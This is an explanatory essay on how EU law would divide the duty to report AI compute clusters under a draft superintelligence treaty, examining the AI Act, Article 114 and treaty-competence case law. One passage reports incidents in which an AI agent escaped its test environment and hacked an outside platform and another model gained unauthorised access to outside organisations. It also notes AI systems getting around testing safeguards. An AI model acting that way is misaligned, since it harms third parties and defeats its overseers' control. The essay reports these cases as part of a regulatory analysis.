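# European Union or member states: who would enact AI treaty duties to report compute clusters

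## The treaty duty and the division of EU powers

Developers train advanced AI models on thousands of specialised AI chips running together in data centres. The chips are expensive, only a few companies can make them, and very large collections of them are hard to hide, so people who design international agreements on AI tend to start with the hardware. Several of their proposals contain a duty of cluster declaration, under which each party to the treaty would report to an international body the location, type and quantity of the AI chips in every group above a set size. No treaty with such a duty is in force.

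In most countries, the domestic steps would be simple in outline. The government would sign the treaty, the legislature would pass a law, and a government office would collect the reports. Each step is more complicated in the European Union because its 27 member states have given some of their lawmaking and treaty-making powers to common institutions and kept the rest. If a treaty required clusters to be declared, the Union, the member states or some combination of them could make companies report, depending on the wording of the AI treaty and on the Union's founding treaties.

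### The duty in the draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a full draft treaty, so the question can be tested on actual wording. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote its fifteen articles and commentary for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards superhuman AI as a likely cause of human extinction. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries would join. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses and concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

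The draft's core provision prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and puts runs above 10²² FLOP under monitoring. The declaration duty exists because nobody can check compliance with this cap without knowing where the chips are.

Article II defines a covered chip cluster as a set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or more memory than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (1,280 gigabytes). One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single H100, which is 989 trillion half-precision operations per second. The chips must also meet at least one of three conditions: they are in the same place, they have more than 25 gigabits per second of total bandwidth between their host machines, or they are networked to work on the same tasks. Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits per second because ordinary internet connections outside data centres are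 slower.

Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building are a covered cluster, even if no cable connects them. Two such servers have exactly 16 chips, which is too few to be covered. By Nvidia's specifications, a single eight-chip server of its later B200 generation has the capacity of about 18 H100s, so it is covered on its own.

The threshold of 16 follows from the training cap. At half of their theoretical speed in 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. They would need a little over seven days to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, and about two years to reach 10²⁴, where training is prohibited. An owner who stays below the threshold could therefore secretly do training that is meant to be monitored, but could hardly do prohibited training.

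The threshold is still low. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares a cluster of this size to the equipment of a well-funded university lab. In Europe the duty would apply to universities and mid-sized firms as well as the big cloud companies. A government would also struggle more to find these smaller owners by other means. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that below 100 it may become quite difficult. To find the smallest clusters, a state would depend heavily on a legal duty to report and on owners obeying it.

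Article V requires each party, within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, to locate its covered clusters, move them into facilities it has declared to a new international office, the Coalition Technical Body, and submit a register of them. The register must list the chips' location, type and quantity, their serial numbers or other identifiers where available, and the interconnects that link them. The party must submit an updated register at least every 90 days. It must also give at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, domestic or international, and wait for the technical body to approve it. For emergency transfers, it may give notice as soon as practicable. Broken chips count as working until the technical body has certified their destruction.

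The transfer rule is broader than the register. It covers "any planned transfer of AI chips", with no mention of the 16-chip threshold, so on a literal reading the sale of a single chip would need approval from the technical body. This seems inconsistent with the paragraph of Article V that lets smaller holdings go unmonitored unless someone combines them into a covered cluster. Negotiators would presumably fix the inconsistency, but until they do, a European legislator would not know whether to write a law for the owners of clusters or for everyone who trades in AI chips.

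The threshold could also change. The head of the technical body may change the size of a covered cluster immediately if delay would be a security risk. The change lasts thirty days unless the Executive Council, which at first includes only the United States and China, approves it for longer. Scher and colleagues mention 8 H100-equivalents as a possible later figure. Any European law that copied the number 16 could be out of date within a month of a decision in which no European government had a vote.

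Article V leaves each party almost entirely free to decide how to get the information from its companies. It names no national office and prescribes no form of law. In the commentary, Scher and colleagues say a government could require owners to report every cluster above the threshold, check distributors' sales records, interview data-centre technicians, or send the police after smuggled chips. Their main precedent is the 1998 act by which the US Congress implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention in domestic law. The draft does direct each signatory to create or empower a domestic agency, but according to MIRI's summary, that duty is in Article IX and concerns the limits on AI research.

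The party would be responsible for a missing declaration, whoever owned the chips. Another party could raise a concern, and the party in question would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If the Executive Council called an inspection, inspectors would have to get access within 24 hours. If it found a violation, the Council could demand extra monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which can include cyber operations and military strikes. The technical body must also pass everything it receives, including the registers, to Washington and Beijing unfiltered, and Article V makes no exception for military clusters.

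Read literally, the preamble excludes the European Union as a party, because it opens with "The States concluding this Agreement" and the EU is not a state. The withdrawal clause also refers to a party's "national sovereignty" and "its country". For Taiwan, an important chip producer that could not easily join as a state, Scher and colleagues suggest a side arrangement like the one under which it already accepts nuclear inspections.

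### Other proposals, and what 2026 has added

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, wrote a looser version of the duty for Italy's 2024 presidency of the G7. CFG's *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management* proposes a Global Compute Registry under a new international consortium, open to all countries. Anyone who possesses a large computing cluster in a participating country would report its location and capacity, and report again when it changed hands. They would also have to verify users' identities and disclose who the users are and what they use the cluster for. The draft agreement's register has no entry for users, but CFG gives no size threshold or deadlines.

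CFG places the duty on the owner, but some legislature would still have to turn it into law, because a consortium created by treaty has no authority of its own over a company in Lyon. CFG cited a domestic measure as its precedent, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required owners of large clusters in the United States to report them. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

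Other drafts regulate training more than hardware. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a treaty with a compute threshold that a network of AI safety institutes would oversee.

So far in 2026 there have been commentary and political appeals, but no rival text with a more precise declaration duty. In May, MIRI still presented its November 2025 draft as the current one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes international proposals of this kind as being at the conceptual or early negotiation stage. The only binding international treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's framework convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), it covers AI systems in general and creates no duty specifically for general-purpose models.

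The closest thing to diplomatic progress came in September 2026, when the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission jointly called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), cites recent cases of AI systems getting around testing safeguards. National leaders and the Commission could sign it together because it is not binding. Before a treaty could be concluded, it would have to be settled whether the member states or the EU had the power to commit Europe.

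### What the Union may do

Two treaties define the European Union's powers. The Treaty on European Union, or TEU, sets out the basic principles, and the longer Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, or TFEU, covers most of the powers field by field. Under the principle of conferral in Article 5 of the TEU, the Union may act only where the member states have given it a power, called a competence, in the treaties. All other powers remain with the member states. Any claim that the Union has competence over chip clusters must therefore rest on a treaty article, not on the convenience of a single European register.

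Some competences are exclusive, meaning that only the Union may use them unless it authorises the member states to act. The customs union and external trade policy are standard examples, so no member state can set its own tariff on chips from Taiwan. Many more competences are shared, including those over the internal market, energy, transport and the environment. In these fields a member state may legislate to the extent that the Union has not. If cluster reporting falls under shared competence, France or Poland could enact its own reporting duty, but would lose that freedom to the extent that the Union later adopted one.

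EU law also distinguishes internal competence, the power to legislate inside the Union, from external competence, the power to make international agreements. The two are connected, but a power to regulate data centres in Europe does not by itself mean that the Union may sign a treaty about them, let alone do so without its member states. The Union has legal personality and concludes treaties in its own name, but it needs external competence to do so, and the other parties must accept it as a party.

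The European Commission, the Union's executive, proposes laws and usually negotiates treaties for the Union. The Council, in which a minister from each national government sits, adopts most laws together with the directly elected European Parliament. The Council also decides whether the Union signs and concludes a treaty, and in many cases it needs Parliament's consent to conclude one. The Court of Justice settles disputes about who holds which power. A member state, the Parliament, the Council or the Commission can ask for the Court's opinion on a planned treaty before the Union commits itself.

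Union laws come mainly in two forms. A regulation binds people and companies directly, in the same words throughout the Union. A directive sets a result that each member state must then write into national law, often within about two years. That extra step matters because the agreement sets a deadline of 120 days. Even a regulation takes a long time to make. The AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, took just over three years from proposal to adoption. The 120 days start only when the agreement enters into force, so Europe could comply, but only by legislating well beforehand.

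### Joining, legislating, enforcing

A treaty duty to report compute clusters raises three questions in Europe, and the answer to one does not settle the others. They are who joins the treaty, who writes the reporting duty into law, and who collects the declarations, checks them and punishes companies that do not file.

The Minamata Convention, a treaty in force since 2017, obliges its parties to reduce the use of mercury, including in dental amalgam. The Union and its member states both joined it, making it what lawyers call a mixed agreement. The Union alone then wrote the main rules in a 2017 regulation. Since 2025, an amended version has barred dentists from using amalgam except where a patient has a specific medical need. The member states enforce these rules, each designating its own authorities and setting its own penalties.

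Member states normally carry out Union law, as Article 291 of the TFEU provides. The Commission supervises governments more than companies, with some exceptions, the best known being competition law. If a government fails to apply a Union law, the Commission can take that government to the Court of Justice, which can eventually impose a fine.

For chip clusters, who joins the treaty would affect what companies have to do. Article V requires the sending and receiving parties in an international transfer to coordinate with the technical body on routing and custody. If France and Italy were separate parties, this rule would cover servers moved from Lyon to Milan, even though there is no customs border between the two cities. It would not apply if the Union were the only party, because the transfer would then be domestic.

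It would be worse if only some EU members joined. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) assumes for the sake of analysis that the NATO states and China sign an agreement with a training cap like the one in the MIRI draft. Twenty-three EU members belong to NATO, which leaves out Austria, Cyprus, Malta and Ireland, the last of which hosts some of Europe's largest concentrations of data centres. Article I of the draft denies non-parties any AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence if left unsupervised, so the 23 would have to stop supplying such chips to four countries in their own single market. That would be very hard to reconcile with the free movement of goods.

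Separating the question of who joins the treaty from the question of who legislates also shows who would be held responsible for any shortcomings. If the member states joined and the Union legislated, a government would have five days to explain to the technical body a gap in a law that it could not amend alone. If the Union joined in its own name, the Commission would probably have to explain the gap, relying on registers compiled by national offices whose staff it neither hires nor directs.

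## Can the Union require companies to declare clusters?

The Union's AI Act already requires AI developers to report on the computing power that goes into a model, but it does not require anyone to declare the chips that supply that power. The Commission could not add such a duty by itself, but Parliament and the Council probably could by passing a new law on the internal market. Their power to legislate on that market, however, is a better legal basis for some parts of a treaty's declaration duty than for others.

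### Compute in the AI Act

Chapter V of the AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies build products on. Its duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a model or has it developed, and puts it on the market.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission may designate smaller models on other grounds, such as their number of business users. Parliament and the Council amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI but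 did not change these rules, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Providers must also keep technical documentation and hand it over on request, unless their model is open-source and has no systemic risk. Under Annex XI, the documentation includes the computational resources used for training, the training time and the energy consumed. An official could work out the minimum size of a cluster from these figures. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, for example, needs an average of about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or at least 1,300 H100s. The official would still not know the chips' locations, owners or serial numbers. Article 55 mentions hardware only in requiring providers of systemic-risk models to protect the "physical infrastructure of the model" against cyberattacks.

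The Commission has unusually strong powers to enforce this chapter. Under Article 88, only the Commission supervises general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. It can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and ask for its source code (Article 92), and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled (Article 93). Article 94 gives providers procedural rights. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules or giving a misleading answer to a request. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus also put the AI Office in sole charge of AI systems that a provider builds on its own model, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains.

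Almost all of this concerns providers. A company in Frankfurt that rents chips to a developer is not the provider of the developer's model, so the Commission cannot send it an Article 91 request. The Commission could ask the developer where it trained the model, but only to check whether the developer complies with the AI Act, not with an AI treaty.

### Why the thresholds do not match

The 16 H100s at which Scher and colleagues set their threshold have a combined speed of about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. At that speed, the time needed to reach the AI Act's threshold is

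10²⁵ FLOP ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 20 years.

The table gives the same calculation for other thresholds and for a larger cluster. The times are for chips running at full speed without a break. Real training runs often reach less than half of that speed, so they would take longer.

| Training compute | Legal meaning | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Monitoring begins under the draft agreement | 7 days | 3 hours |
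| 10²³ FLOP | Commission's rough guide to what counts as a general-purpose model | 73 days | 28 hours |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Draft agreement prohibits larger runs | 2 years | 12 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | AI Act presumes systemic risk | 20 years | 117 days |

The 10²³ figure comes from non-binding guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025. An owner of 17 H100s who trained and sold a model of that size might therefore have to keep documentation under the AI Act, but would be far below the threshold for the duty to notify.

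The AI Act's threshold is also ten times higher than the draft agreement's cap. Under the agreement, nobody could lawfully train a new model large enough to be presumed to pose systemic risk unless the Coalition Technical Body granted an exemption. The Commission would therefore receive almost no notifications about new models, but the treaty would still require a register of every covered cluster.

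The AI Act and the treaty also differ in geographic reach. The AI Act applies to any provider that puts a model on the Union market, wherever the provider is based. A developer that trains a model in Texas and sells it in Paris must notify the Commission, even if it owns no chips in Europe. A cluster in Finland might train models sold only in Japan, or only run finished models for users. The AI Act would not cover that cluster, but the treaty would require Finland to declare it.

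### What the Commission could change on its own

The AI Act lets the Commission amend some of its details through delegated acts, which are legally binding but skip the full legislative procedure. The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold, for example by lowering it to 10²⁴, add benchmarks, update the criteria for designating models and amend the documentation list in Annex XI. It could arguably also require providers to record the number, type and location of the chips they used to train a model, if it could justify the change by technological developments.

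The Commission could do little more than this by delegated act. Under Article 290 of the TFEU, a delegated act may supplement or amend only the non-essential elements of a law, and the legislature must define the scope of the power. Who has to obey a law is clearly an essential element. Nothing in the AI Act empowers the Commission to put duties on data-centre operators who provide no model, and an operator could ask the EU courts to annul a delegated act that tried to do so.

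Delegated acts are not especially quick either, because Parliament and the Council have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. They can agree to waive it, but the head of the treaty's technical body could change the size threshold for covered clusters overnight.

### The research exemption

Much of what an AI treaty would cover happens before a model reaches the market, and the AI Act largely exempts that stage. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its release. Article 2(6) excludes models that exist only for scientific research and development.

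The reach of these exemptions has become a practical problem for the Commission. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office found the documents that the two companies volunteered insufficient and sent them formal requests for information (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026, citing Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could nonetheless count as a failure of risk assessment (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). In early December the Commission was still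 assessing the companies' replies, and formal proceedings could begin that month or in January.

The text supports both sides. Article 2(8) broadly exempts "any" testing, and it would be odd to exclude tests that go wrong. But Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of those models, which would mean little if development were wholly exempt. Article 2(8) also does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but the AI Act defines that as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, so an accidental escape does not fit the definition well. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) reads the scientific exemption as covering only models that a provider trains and deploys exclusively for research, but accepts that experiments before deployment do not in themselves make the AI Act apply.

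If the Commission wins the dispute, it will have more say over how developers test their models but will gain no power over hardware, including chip clusters. A university that uses its cluster only for research would still be outside the AI Act, but Article V of the draft agreement has no exception for research clusters.

### Registers and bills that come closer to hardware

The closest existing equivalent to a cluster register comes from cybersecurity law. Under Article 27 of the 2022 NIS2 Directive, cloud providers, data-centre service providers and several other kinds of digital company must register with a national authority. They give their name, their main address and other legal establishments in the Union, their contact details, their IP address ranges and the member states where they offer services. The authorities pass most of this to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which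 keeps a single registry.

Officials could use the registry to find out whom to ask about chips, but not to locate the chips. A company whose main establishment is an office in Dublin would normally register only in Ireland, even if its servers are in Milan. The directive also excludes most small firms, and according to its preamble, the definition of data-centre services does not cover a data centre that a company runs for its own purposes. An AI developer or a bank with its own cluster might therefore be missing from this part of the registry. A duty to declare clusters could still use the same reporting route, from company to national authority to Union agency.

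Two bills from June 2026 deal with computing capacity more directly. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) is a proposed regulation that aims to triple the Union's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. Under Article 15, the Commission would monitor the available computing capacity, the demand for it and the gap between the two. The Commission and the member states would collect the information, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). In explaining Article 15, the Commission mentions no duty on individual operators to report their chips.

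The Commission wants these figures to find shortages, and national totals would be enough for that, but a treaty body would need to know which building holds which chips. The planned staffing also suggests that the data collection would be modest, since the Commission asks for only 25 full-time posts to run the entire law, including its provisions on cloud procurement and support for strategic projects.

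Parliament and the Council could still amend the bill to require operators to report the capacity of each site. They have an equal say on it, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* summary. They might be reluctant to add this duty, because the bill is meant to attract investment in data centres, and a register designed to help limit AI training would be unlikely to do that. The Irish law firm Arthur Cox expects adoption in 2027 or 2028 at the earliest.

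The other bill, Chips Act 2.0, covers semiconductor supply. According to Arthur Cox, the Commission would map supply chains and run a platform, described as a digital twin of them, through which it could gather information before declaring a crisis. It could also classify data centres as a "risk-prone" sector. Operators would then get recommendations, such as mapping their suppliers or buying from more than one. If too few complied, the Commission could impose binding measures such as risk assessments and stockpiling.

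These rules might require some data-centre operators to examine their chip purchases closely for the first time. But the operators would be identifying chips they might be unable to get, while a cluster declaration lists the chips they already have. Both bills would need substantial amendment to give a treaty body what it needs.

### Testing a new law under Article 114

A new law would need a legal basis in the founding treaties, and the strongest candidate is Article 114 of the TFEU. It allows Parliament and the Council to harmonise national laws so that the internal market can work. The AI Act rests mainly on this article, and the preamble to the Digital Omnibus on AI, officially *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), cites it too.

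Article 114 does not give the Union a general power to regulate business. The Court of Justice made this clear in the Tobacco Advertising case of 2000 (C-376/98), when it annulled a directive that banned nearly all tobacco advertising. The Court accepted that a ban on advertisements in magazines could help the market, because magazines cross borders and national rules on their contents differed. But the directive also banned advertisements on posters, parasols and ashtrays, and banning those did nothing for trade. The directive also did not guarantee that complying products could move freely between countries.

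After that case, the legislature has to show that national rules differ or are likely to, that the differences would obstruct trade or appreciably distort competition, and that the new law would actually help. If it can show all this, it may also pursue another aim, such as public health, and that aim may even be decisive.

No member state appears to have a law on declaring chip clusters yet, so the Union would have to rely on likely future differences between national laws. It did so successfully in Vodafone (C-58/08, 2010), in which mobile operators challenged a regulation capping roaming charges. Member states were under pressure to act against high prices, and the Court accepted that they would probably do so in different ways. An AI treaty would create stronger pressure. If the member states were parties, each would have 120 days to collect registers from its companies, and 27 legislatures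 would be unlikely to choose the same forms, deadlines and penalties. Without a treaty, the argument would be much weaker, because the Court has said that an abstract risk of obstacles is not enough.

Differing national rules would create obstacles to trade for cloud companies. A company with data centres in five countries might have to file five different registers, and could save money by moving its chips to the country with the laxest rules. National rules on transfers would interfere with trade more directly, since a company might need permission to move its own servers across a border. The draft agreement also requires parties to make reasonable efforts to monitor the sale of AI chips, which are goods, and the internal market was created for trade in goods.

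A university that owns 20 H100s and never rents them out is a harder case because its declaration, rather like the ashtrays, would have little to do with trade. But the Court has since been more flexible. In a 2003 case about the salaries of Austrian public employees (C-465/00), it held that a law based on Article 114 need not have a link to free movement in every situation it covers. Including universities could therefore be lawful if the law as a whole served the market, especially since universities and companies buy the same chips.

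The legislature would also have to include something in the law that helps the market. A law that only ordered companies to send information to a treaty body would probably fail. A better law would set a single format for declarations and let companies move a server declared in one member state to another without registering it again.

### Security as the real purpose

An AI treaty's purpose would be to prevent a catastrophe rather than to help cloud companies, but this is less of a problem for Article 114 than it seems. After the terrorist attacks in Paris in 2015, the Union used Article 114 to tighten its Firearms Directive, banning some semi-automatic weapons for most civilians. The Czech Republic argued that the real aim was to fight crime and terrorism, and that the treaties do not allow the Union to harmonise national laws on crime prevention. The Court rejected the challenge in 2019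 (C-482/17). It held that the original directive had made it easier to move civilian firearms between countries, subject to security safeguards, and that the legislature was entitled to update those safeguards as circumstances changed.

The directive also requires member states to keep a computerised record of each firearm's type, make, model, calibre and serial number, and the names and addresses of its supplier and owner. A register of AI chips would look much the same. But the comparison is limited because the Court relied heavily on the Union amending an existing market law, and there is no Union law on chip clusters to amend. The Union could amend the AI Act instead, but it would have to explain what a hardware register adds to a law about models.

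A closer precedent for a reporting duty is a 2006 Union directive that required phone and internet companies to store data about their customers' communications so that the police could use it to investigate serious crime. Ireland argued that the directive was really criminal law. The Court disagreed in 2009 (C-301/06), because national rules on storing data differed, compliance was expensive, and the directive regulated what the companies did, not how the police used the data.

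That last point could cause trouble for an AI treaty. In 2006 the Court annulled the Union's decision to conclude an agreement on passing airline passengers' data to the United States (C-317/04). The transfers served public security, so Article 114's predecessor could not be the legal basis for the agreement. By analogy, Article 114 may let the Union require a company in Lyon to declare its chips to a European office, but may not let that office pass the declaration to a treaty body that would share it with the United States and China. The AI Act lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it, but that clause is for enforcing rules on AI products, not for verifying a security treaty.

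Article 114 would probably support a duty on companies to declare commercial clusters to a European or national office. The case is less certain for clusters with no commercial use, and weakest for the onward transfer. Military clusters would need separate treatment, since the AI Act already leaves national security to the member states and a new market law would very likely do the same.

### Other possible legal bases

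The Court looks at a law's aim and content to decide which treaty article it should rest on. If a law has several purposes, the Court normally goes by the main one. The legislature cannot choose an article just because its procedure is the most convenient.

Article 207 gives the Union exclusive competence over trade with the rest of the world. It would be a suitable legal basis for a duty to report imports and exports of AI chips. The Union's export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses are already based on it, and those rules also require permits for moving a few of the most sensitive items between member states. But a law belongs under Article 207 only if it is essentially meant to promote, facilitate or govern foreign trade and has direct effects on it. A register of chips that have been in a Frankfurt data centre for three years does not meet that test.

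The Union already divides the regulation of drug precursors between two laws in this way. These precursors are ordinary chemicals that criminals can use to make illegal drugs, and a 1988 United Nations convention requires its parties to monitor them. One EU regulation, based on the predecessor of Article 114, requires companies to obtain a licence or register, and to report on their transactions inside the Union. The other, based on the predecessor of Article 207, covers imports and exports. An AI treaty could lead to the same arrangement, with one law for clusters and another for chips that cross the external border.

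The Union has used Article 194, which covers energy policy, to make larger data centres report their energy consumption. A cluster declaration has a different purpose, even if electricity use might help inspectors find hidden chips. In 2012 the Court annulled a Council regulation that required member states to notify the Commission of investment projects in energy infrastructure (C-490/10). The Council had based the regulation on a general treaty article on collecting information, but the Court held that its purpose belonged to energy policy and that it should have rested on Article 194. A duty to report needs the legal basis of the policy it serves, so the Union could not base a cluster register on the general article.

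Where the EU treaties provide no specific power, the Union can fall back on Article 352, which lets it act to achieve one of their objectives. The Council must agree unanimously, so a single government could block the law, and Parliament must consent. Germany's representative may vote in favour only after the German parliament has passed a law to allow it. The Union also cannot use Article 352 to pursue objectives of the common foreign and security policy, which is a serious weakness for a treaty about catastrophic risk. Article 352 would make sense only for parts of the duty unconnected with the market, and it might not be available even for those.

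### Necessity and burden

Even where the Union has competence, it must respect two principles in Article 5 of the TEU. Under subsidiarity, it may act in a field of shared competence only if the member states cannot achieve the aim well enough alone. Under proportionality, it may not go further than the aim requires.

Subsidiarity should be easy to satisfy, because clusters can cross borders. Suppose a company has two eight-chip H100 servers in Aachen and one in Liège, and uses all three to train one model. Under the draft agreement, these 24 chips are a covered cluster. German authorities would count 16 chips and Belgian authorities eight, neither above the threshold. Only an authority with data from both countries would notice that the company had to declare them. National parliaments can object to a bill on subsidiarity grounds within eight weeks, and if a third of them do, the Commission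 must reconsider it. The Court has never annulled a Union law on this ground alone.

Proportionality is more of an obstacle, mainly because the draft agreement's threshold is so low. A cloud company with 50,000 chips already tracks them by serial number and could produce a register every 90 days at little cost. For a physics department with three servers, the same duty would be a nuisance. The legislature could answer that small clusters are the hardest for inspectors to find by other means. It could also cite the treaty's wording if the Union or its members had already signed. The Court generally gives the legislature wide discretion in such matters and intervenes only if a measure is manifestly inappropriate. It would probably look harder at the draft's other requirement, that owners move their chips into declared facilities, because that interferes with property.

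The Court would also look harder at a law that collected personal data. It upheld the data-storage directive against Ireland's challenge in 2009, but struck it down in 2014 (C-293/12) for violating the privacy of practically everyone in Europe. The draft agreement's register carries little of this risk, because a list of chips, addresses and serial numbers is mostly business information. CFG's proposed registry would carry much more, because it would also cover the clusters' users.

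### Could a member state go first?

If the Union has not legislated on clusters, a member state might want to pass its own law, but the AI Act could prevent this. The Act harmonises national rules fully, so member states may not add their own requirements in the areas it covers. According to its preamble, it prevents them from imposing "restrictions on the development, marketing and use of AI systems" unless it expressly allows such restrictions. Article 2(11) expressly allows stricter laws to protect workers, which implies that states need permission for other additions.

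Member states can probably still require owners to declare hardware. Under a protocol to the founding treaties, when the Union acts in a field of shared competence, it takes over only the elements that its law governs. The AI Act governs AI systems and models, and has no rules on who may own chips or what owners must report about them. A national law that only required owners to file a list of their hardware would not restrict AI development. By contrast, a national ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would prohibit models that the AI Act allows on the market.

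The Union's older rules on online services may be a bigger problem. Under the E-Commerce Directive of 2000, an online company is subject mainly to the rules of the member state where it is established. Italy had required online platforms based in other member states, including Airbnb and Amazon, to join a national register and supply information about their finances. In May 2024 the Court held that the directive did not allow this. If Italy made all cloud providers declare their clusters, a provider based in Ireland could argue that the directive does not allow that either.

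Italy would have a stronger legal position if it imposed the duty on everyone who keeps AI chips in Italy, whatever their business, because the directive covers online services and not physical equipment as such. It might still have to notify the Commission of the draft law and wait three months before adopting it, as member states must do with new technical rules on products and online services. If a government skipped a required notification, its courts could not enforce the rule against companies.

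## When the Union alone may join a treaty

A member state that can still legislate on chip clusters may have lost the power to sign a treaty about them. Article 216 of the TFEU sets out when the Union may conclude an international agreement, and Article 3(2) sets out when it has exclusive competence to do so. When the Union has exclusive competence, no member state may join unless the Union authorises it. Scher and colleagues drafted their agreement for states, but its clauses can still show how the two articles would apply to a version open to the Union.

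### How Articles 216 and 3(2) fit together

The Union may conclude an agreement under Article 216(1) in four situations: where the founding treaties provide for it, where the agreement is necessary to achieve one of the treaties' objectives within the Union's policies, where a binding Union act provides for it, and where the agreement is likely to affect common rules or alter their scope. Common rules are laws the Union has already adopted, such as the AI Act.

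Article 3(2), which is narrower, gives the Union exclusive competence to conclude an international agreement when a legislative act of the Union provides for it, when the Union needs it to exercise its internal competence, or "in so far as its conclusion may affect common rules or alter their scope".

An agreement can therefore satisfy Article 216 but not Article 3(2). For example, an AI treaty might serve an objective of the internal market without affecting any existing Union law. The Union could then join, but its competence would be shared, and the member states could join too. In a 2017 case about an international rail convention (C-600/14), the Court of Justice ruled that the Union can make agreements in fields of shared competence before it has legislated internally, rejecting Germany's argument that it could not.

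No Union law provides for an agreement on AI hardware. The AI Act mentions agreements with non-EU countries only on side issues, such as letting foreign bodies certify AI products for the European market.

The necessity ground would not help the Union much either, because the Court has read it strictly. It goes back to a 1977 opinion (Opinion 1/76) on a plan to take surplus barges off the Rhine. Swiss barges also used the river, so the European Community, the Union's predecessor, could not have carried out the plan by legislating only for its own members. Later rulings confined the ground to cases like this, in which an internal law would not work without an international agreement. A European cluster register would work even if no other country kept one. It would do little about dangerous training elsewhere, which is a reason to have a treaty but does not justify excluding the member states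 from it.

That leaves the effect on common rules, which has produced most of the case law.

### The AETR rule

Lawyers call this ground the AETR or ERTA rule, after the French and English abbreviations of a European agreement on lorry drivers' working hours. In 1969 the Community adopted a regulation on driving and rest times. Its members were meanwhile negotiating the AETR, which had similar rules, with other European countries. In March 1970 they agreed in the Council to continue the talks themselves, and the Commission sued.

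In 1971 the Court held (22/70) that once the Community has adopted common rules, its members may no longer, individually or together, take on obligations towards other countries that affect those rules. Wolters Kluwer's *It takes one to tango?* explains that this was meant to keep the market united and Community law uniform. The Commission still lost the case because the talks were so far advanced that changing the negotiator could have endangered the agreement.

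Opinion 1/03, from 2006, set out how to apply the principle. It concerned the new Lugano Convention, which determines which country's courts hear a cross-border civil dispute. A Community regulation already did this among the member states, and the convention would extend similar rules to Switzerland, Norway and Iceland. The Court held that exclusive competence has to follow from a specific analysis of how the agreement relates to existing law. The analysis must consider the area each set of rules covers, the nature and content of the rules, and the foreseeable development of Union law.

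The Court found that the Community's competence was exclusive, even though a clause in the convention let member states go on applying Community law among themselves. A compute treaty could contain a similar clause, for instance so that its transfer rules would not apply to servers moved from Lyon to Milan. This would be convenient for companies, but it would not prove that the treaty left Union law unaffected.

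The Lisbon Treaty put the rule in Article 3(2) in 2009. The first big test of the new wording was a planned convention on broadcasters' rights in their signals. Woods and Peers (2014) explain that the complicated rules in this field reflect the traditionally national nature of broadcasting markets. In December 2011 the Council and the national governments decided that the Union and its members would negotiate jointly. The CJEU annulled that decision in *European Commission v Council of European Union* (2014, C-114/12). Some of the rights under discussion had no equivalent in Union law, but the Court did not require complete overlap. It looked at the protection of broadcasters as a whole and found that Union rules covered it to a large extent.

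The Court also held that the protocol on shared competence, which limits how far a Union law displaces national legislation, does not apply to Article 3(2). A Union law can therefore restrict a member state's power to make treaties more than its power to legislate.

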